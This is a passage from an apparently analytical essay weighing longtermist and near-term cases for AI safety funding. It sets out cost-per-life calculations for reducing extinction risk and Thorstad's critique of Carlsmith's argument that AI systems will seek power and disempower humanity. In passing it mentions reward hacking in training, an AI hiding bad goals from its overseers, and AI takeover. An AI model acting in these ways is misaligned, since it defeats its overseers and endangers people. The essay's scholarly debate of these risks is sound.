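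The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a more practical objection in "'Long-Termism' vs. 'Existential Risk'" (2022). He points out that an AI catastrophe might come within a few decades and kill his readers and everyone they know, so people don't need a theory about the year 30,000 to want to prevent it. He thinks longtermism rarely leads to different actions from thoughtful concern for the near future, though it might favour slow improvements in economic growth or in people's values.

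This was more persuasive in 2022 than it is now. Some longtermists have since shifted their focus from extinction to who will control a future they expect to continue anyway, as the discussion Hutchinson started in 2026 shows. Someone who simply doesn't want to die would have less reason to make that shift.

#### The founders' vocabulary

Critics accused of quoting an unrepresentative part of this literature can reasonably reply that the people who wrote about galaxies also founded the field and chose many of its words. Yudkowsky announced the first version of his design to the Extropians in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), and Bostrom was discussing AI with the same group two years earlier. Bostrom also wrote or co-wrote much of what later researchers read about existential risk. A historian of the field couldn't reasonably leave out its founders' hopes just because they wrote about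 some of those hopes in other papers.

This answer establishes a connection between people, which the historical claim requires. Whether people who adopt the vocabulary also adopt the hopes depends on the term. Anyone who uses "existential risk" in Bostrom's sense accepts a definition that includes lost potential. But someone can study "reward hacking", the robot's trick with its camera, without accepting any view about posthumans, even if they learned the term from a person who wants to become one.

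Bristow and colleagues trace alignment work back to control problems that researchers described in the mid-twentieth century, well before the Extropians. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how to ensure that thinking machines "do not harm humans and other morally relevant beings", and whether the machines themselves might have moral status. An engineer from the 1950s would have recognised the first concern, though perhaps found the second strange.

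### What a reduction in risk costs

A cost calculation is the easiest way to test the claim that the case for AI safety depends on future people. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, it would save eight million of them in expectation, at $1,250 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the programme would be better value even counting only people alive today.

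If the same money bought only the reduction in existential risk given in Bostrom's most famous sentence, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, the expected number of living people saved would be 8 × 10^-11. Each life saved would cost more than 10^20 dollars, or about a million years of the world's present economic output.

| Reduction in extinction risk for $10 billion | Living people saved | Cost per living person saved | Cost per life with 10^14 future people |
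|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $1,250 | 10 cents |
| 0.03 percentage points | about 2.5 million | about $4,000 | about 30 cents |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | $125 million | $10,000 |
| One billionth of one billionth of a percentage point | 8 × 10^-11 | $1.25 × 10^20 | $10^16 |

Someone who counts only living people should prefer the programme to bednets if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Below that, the choice depends increasingly on whether future people count.

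Nobody knows which row is realistic. The first row assumes the money is ten times as effective as in Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious estimate. Belfield's suggestion about good policies is far more optimistic than either figure. A funder who says living people are reason enough should be able to explain why the money would be nearly as effective as the first row assumes.

A government can apply a much easier test than a charity when deciding whether to spend money on preventing catastrophes. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role" (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more. They are sympathetic to longtermism but think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it could require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices that voters would never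 accept.

Governments may not need it. About 340 million people live in the United States, so reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 of them in expectation. If the American government paid the whole $10 billion and counted only American lives, it would spend about $29,000 per life saved. Its agencies commonly consider a safety measure worthwhile at $10 million or more per life. At $10 million, a reduction of only 0.0003 percentage points would be enough.

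Thornley and Shulman show that AI safety work passes this test, so a government could fund it for the same reasons that it funds safer roads. This doesn't make AI safety a better use of money than bednets, which pass the test far more easily. Rich countries can afford to spend a great deal on protecting their own citizens, and most of that spending saves fewer lives per dollar than malaria charities do.

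Critics may suspect that longtermists are choosing an argument voters will like. Thornley and Shulman do advise longtermists to campaign for policies based on cost-benefit analysis, partly because these would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. Their advice is good evidence that some people who make the cost-benefit argument have other reasons as well. It also suggests that the argument works, since people who care intensely about the far future think it would get them most of what they want.

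### Objections to the argument for danger

These cost estimates all assume that AI might kill everyone, which a critic can dispute without mentioning anyone's hopes. Thorstad considers Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument for this risk. Its first premises are that by 2070, powerful AI systems that can act on plans will be possible and affordable, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The next is that systems with bad goals will be much easier to build than safe ones, while still looking attractive enough to use. The remaining premises are that some of these systems will seek power over people, that this will end with humanity losing all control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe.

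Only the last step is about what makes a future good or bad. Thorstad mentions philosophers who might reject this step because they don't think creating happy people improves the world, or because they think our descendants might suffer. But if humanity loses control because the machines kill everyone, these philosophers can still object to the killing.

Thorstad concentrates on the step about seeking power. He separates three claims that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis can make easy to confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, much stronger claim that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control.

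He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI could likewise have many uses for power and still not want to overthrow humanity to get it. To show that it would want to, someone must explain why it would care so little about the harm this would do, or care so much about something else that the harm hardly mattered.

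Safety researchers often answer with cases in which training went wrong. One system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys it no longer needed. Thorstad accepts the example but doesn't think it shows that a far more capable system would accept human extinction. Many such examples involve very simple programs, whereas language models learn from a huge range of human writing and can recognise absurd readings of an instruction. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

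This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Answering a question about ethics is different from acting well when an opportunity arises, and Thorstad notes that a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also allows for a superintelligence that knows exactly why people object to an action and does it anyway. Thorstad would reply that current models seem to both recite moral reasons and respond to them, so people who predict a catastrophe need to show that this will change.

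Some researchers have tried to replace the examples with proofs. Alexander Turner and colleagues built a mathematical model in which most possible goals, in a certain sense, favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that this doesn't establish the strong claim, because keeping options open is a long way from taking control of the world.

Disagreement about how dangerous AI is can also change the estimated cost of saving a life. If Thorstad persuaded someone that the total risk of extinction from AI was only 0.01%, then $10 billion could save at most 800,000 living people in expectation, even if it eliminated the risk. At $12,500 per life, someone who counted only living people should buy bednets instead. But someone who counted 10^14 future people would still be paying about a dollar per life. Longtermists can therefore accept a much lower estimate of the risk and still conclude that AI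 safety is the better thing to fund.
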